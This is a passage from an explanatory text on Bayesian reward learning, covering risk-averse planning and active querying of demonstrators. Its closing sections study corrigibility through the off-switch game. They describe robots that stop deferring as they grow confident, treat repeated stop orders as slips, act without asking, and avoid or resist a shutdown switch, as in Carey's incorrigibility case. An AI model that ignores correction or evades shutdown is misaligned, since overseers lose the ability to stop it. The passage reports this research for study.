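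Brown and Niekum developed a general way to compute such bounds. They sample rewards from the posterior, calculate the plan's loss relative to the best plan for each reward, and sort the losses. To allow for sampling error, they choose a loss slightly above the percentile they want. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss is a 95 per cent confidence bound on the 95th percentile. They suggest that a hospital robot learning to lift patients out of bed could keep requesting demonstrations until this bound is low enough. Because the bound is computed from the posterior, a wrong model of the person makes the bound wrong too.

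### Planning for the worst tenth

A cautious learner can maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of planning with the posterior mean. CVaR is the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. For the muddy path, the worst tenth consists of the 7 per cent chance of −16 and another 3 per cent at −12, which average −14.8. A learner that plans for the worst tenth therefore takes the 10 dry steps, which are worth −10 whatever w is.

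Caution matters most for things the demonstrations never covered. Suppose a new map has patches of red ground, which appear in none of the recorded walks. The learner has a feature for red ground but no evidence about its weight, so it relies on its prior, under which there is a 90 per cent chance that red ground is harmless and a 10 per cent chance that each red cell takes away an extra 5 points.

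| | 4 steps, 2 on red ground | 6 ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| If red ground is harmless | −4 | −6 |
| If red ground is harmful | −14 | −6 |
| Mean | −5 | −6 |
| Worst tenth | −14 | −6 |

Crossing the red ground is better on average, but going around is better in the worst tenth of cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) lets the designer choose a compromise by maximising λ times the mean plus 1 − λ times the CVaR. In this example, the learner crosses the red ground only if λ is above 8/9. Given samples from the posterior, a linear program can find the best policy for any λ.

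Brown and colleagues prefer CVaR to a percentile because a percentile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. If the chance of harm were 5 per cent, the tenth percentile for the red route would be −4, however harmful the ground might be. The CVaR would be −9, the average of −4 and −14.

The learner can also measure results relative to the demonstrator, which can change its decision. Suppose there is also an independent 10 per cent chance that every step loses 5 points instead of 1. The long route now scores −30 in its worst tenth and the shorter red route scores −21, so a learner that judges routes by total reward crosses the red ground. But if it compares each route with a recorded walk of 6 dry steps, the long route never does worse than the walk, while the red route does 7.2 points worse in its worst tenth, so it takes the long route. Brown and colleagues likewise found,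 in a grid with red and white cells, that the most cautious learner took a short cut through a red cell when it measured total reward, but avoided red completely when it measured results against the demonstration.

*Inverse Reward Design* tested a similar idea with a reward function that a designer had written for a grid without lava. The robot treated this function as evidence about what the designer wanted, which left the value of lava uncertain. With risk-averse planning, it avoided lava in a new grid, even when it had only raw observations, with no feature marking lava. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), two risk-averse models ranked mud below grass and asphalt because its weight was so uncertain. A comparison model implicitly gave mud a weight of zero, so it preferred mud to grass.

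Planning for the worst tenth of cases instead of the mean can bring only small gains. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two in their 2026 gridworld tests of QVIRL. With samples from the exact posterior, planning for the worst tenth raised the average score in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1, which is within the margin of error. The average over the whole posterior fell by 4.4 points, and the score under the true reward stayed about the same. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, the worst-tenth score rose by only 0.7 points and the overall average fell by 16.8.

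Caution also makes a learner miss good options in unfamiliar places. In the same tests, the policy that was best under the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of the posterior, because it did not avoid cells the learner knew little about. Brown and colleagues warn that a car that plans only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway. Where there are no demonstrations, the learner's caution depends entirely on its prior. If the prior had given red ground a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the worst tenth would have averaged −5, and the learner would have walked across the red ground.

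### Which demonstration to request

The learner could ask the person about the red ground instead of avoiding it. To ask, it chooses the state in which the person should act or begin a demonstration. The environment is fixed, unlike in an earlier section, where the learner chose which environment to watch the person in.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the state where the current plan might lose the most. Their method, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

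1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the best plan for the most probable one.
2. For each state, calculate a high percentile of the plan's loss from there, such as the 95th.
3. Ask the person what to do in the state with the highest figure, and update the posterior.
4. Stop when the highest figure falls below a limit set by the designer.

A learner can also ask where it expects the answer to give the most information about the reward. The two rules may lead to different questions. Suppose w is either 1.2 or 3, with equal odds, and β = 1. At the original fork, the dry route is best in both cases, so the learner loses nothing by taking it. At another fork, a sandy path is equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse than its alternative. The person's choice gives 0.19 bits of information on average at the original fork and 0.16 at the other, so the information rule selects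 the original fork, even though the answer cannot change what the learner does there. ActiveVaR selects the fork with the sandy path, where one answer lowers the expected loss from 0.5 points to 0.27.

On simulated 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than asking at random or asking where the learner was least sure of the person's policy. Brown and colleagues also tested questions in which the robot shows a trajectory and the person marks its good and bad parts. An information-based method learned more per question, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

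Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness in ActiveVaR. For example, a route might have two forks in a row, where a wrong turn loses 2 points at the first and 10 at the second. A plan that might be wrong at both can lose 12 points starting from the first fork and 10 starting from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first, where the answer can save only 2. This problem arises when the person answers about a single choice, because a complete walk from the first fork would show the right turn at both.

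Another rule, requesting a demonstration from wherever the person's next action is hardest to predict, can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a jail cell that nobody can leave. Every action there has the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational person chooses at random. The learner kept requesting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful.

### How many questions are enough

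Bajgar and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions. The aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, according to the posterior, its expected loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method, PAC-EIG, compares the learner's planned action in each state with every alternative. The planned action may be at least as good, worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, or worse by at least that much. PAC-EIG selects the question expected to reveal most about which of these is true.

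The proof starts from the fact that a policy whose choices each lose at most Δ can lose no more than Δ/(1 − γ) in total. If it loses ε or more, there must be a state where its action is worse than the best one by at least (1 − γ)ε. Suppose no policy meets the PAC condition yet. With n states, at least one state then has a probability of δ/n or more of containing such a mistake. A Boltzmann-rational person would act differently there depending on whether the learner's action was right, so each answer provides at least a certain minimum of information on average. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually reach the target. With k actions, the expected number of questions is at most

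4·log 3·k³(k − 1)⁴n² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

This was the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect demonstrators, but the bound is far too loose for planning an experiment. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions. The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows β and the dynamics, and that its prior is right.

In practice, far fewer were enough. On random grids of 100 cells with two possible starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the learner expects to visit met the target within 50 questions, with no loss under the true reward. ActiveVaR and the rule based on information about the reward did worse. But on 8-by-8 grids where the learner could start anywhere, ActiveVaR did about as well as the new methods. In the jail grid, both rules from Bajgar and colleagues found the best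 policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

The 2026 QVIRL paper extended these tests to a simulated lunar landing. The learner began with one full demonstration and then chose starting points for 10-step segments. Choosing them by ActiveVaR or by information about the reward worked substantially better than choosing at random. On small grids, QVIRL's questions were almost as useful as those based on the exact posterior. With AVRIL, the earlier method whose uncertainty estimates were unreliable, learning stalled after 10 questions. All these tests of QVIRL and PAC-EIG used simulated demonstrators.

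### Why a machine might accept correction

This uncertainty also matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed three principles for beneficial AI: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what these are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues describe Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as one way to apply these principles, with the prior expressing the initial uncertainty and the demonstrations providing the evidence.

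A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes this incentive. Their robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

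Suppose a robot can take a short cut through its owner's garden. It assigns an 80 per cent chance to the owner valuing this at +2 and a 20 per cent chance to the owner valuing it at −5, perhaps because of new seedlings. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, because the owner stops the robot only when the short cut is bad.

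More generally, if the action is worth g with probability p and −l otherwise, waiting is better than the next best option by

min{(1 − p)·l, p·g}.

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both outcomes possible. It depends on the person's decision carrying information about the action's value. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would be no better than choosing between acting and switching off.

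People sometimes press the switch by mistake. If the owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, waiting is still worth 1.40. The robot does better by acting without asking only when β falls below about 0.15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

But the robot stops deferring as it becomes more confident. With β = 1, it ignores the owner once it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the short cut is good, because the owner's mistakes would then do more harm than the rare bad short cut. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in simulations where a robot learned reward weights from orders. The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that really were best. If its model is right, this makes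 it more useful than a robot that always obeys. Designers could keep the robot deferring by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available.

The result also assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which only the person knows which version of an operating system a computer runs, and only the robot knows which version its file-deletion code suits. If the robot always waits for approval, the best average result is 1. If it runs code for the older version without asking and waits only when the code is for the newer one, the average is 1.75. In this example, even a perfectly rational person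 is better off with a robot that sometimes acts without asking. Giving the person more information can even make the best robot defer less.

### When the belief is confidently wrong

The most serious objection concerns a robot that is certain and mistaken. Suppose the short cut really is worth −5, but the robot gives this a probability of one in a million. With β = 1, each order to stop multiplies the odds of the bad outcome against the good one by about 8. If the robot treats the orders as independent, it ignores the first five and begins to defer after the sixth. If it gives the bad outcome a probability of zero, it treats every order as a slip, however many it receives.

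A learner can become this certain without a programming error, as it did after watching the short-sighted walker at the swamp. Missing features have a similar effect. If a robot has features only for steps and mud, and its owner orders it to take the long way because of a dog, the order looks like a mistake to the robot. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed.

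Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case where one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward model. The robot must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. This error alone lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that anyone can gain. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot has no incentive to obey it. Carey concludes that the theorems on deferring don't replace a working shutdown button, since the button is most needed when the rest of the design has failed.

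One reply is to give the learner a richer model. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models included unnecessary features obeyed more than robots with exactly the right ones, and still did better in the end than robots that always obeyed. They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any plausible weights would make each order the best action. If often none would, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Carey objects that such a test protects only against the kinds of error it can detect.

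Carey suggests making the robot obey shutdown orders regardless of what it believes, so that safety depends on one small part of the program instead of the whole reward model. In the example, the person can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. However, a faulty robot may avoid the places where the switch works. If the robot is rewarded for shutting down, a large enough reward makes even a robot with no faults switch itself off. If the reward only matches what the robot expects to gain by continuing, the smallest advantage from avoiding the switch makes the robot avoid it.
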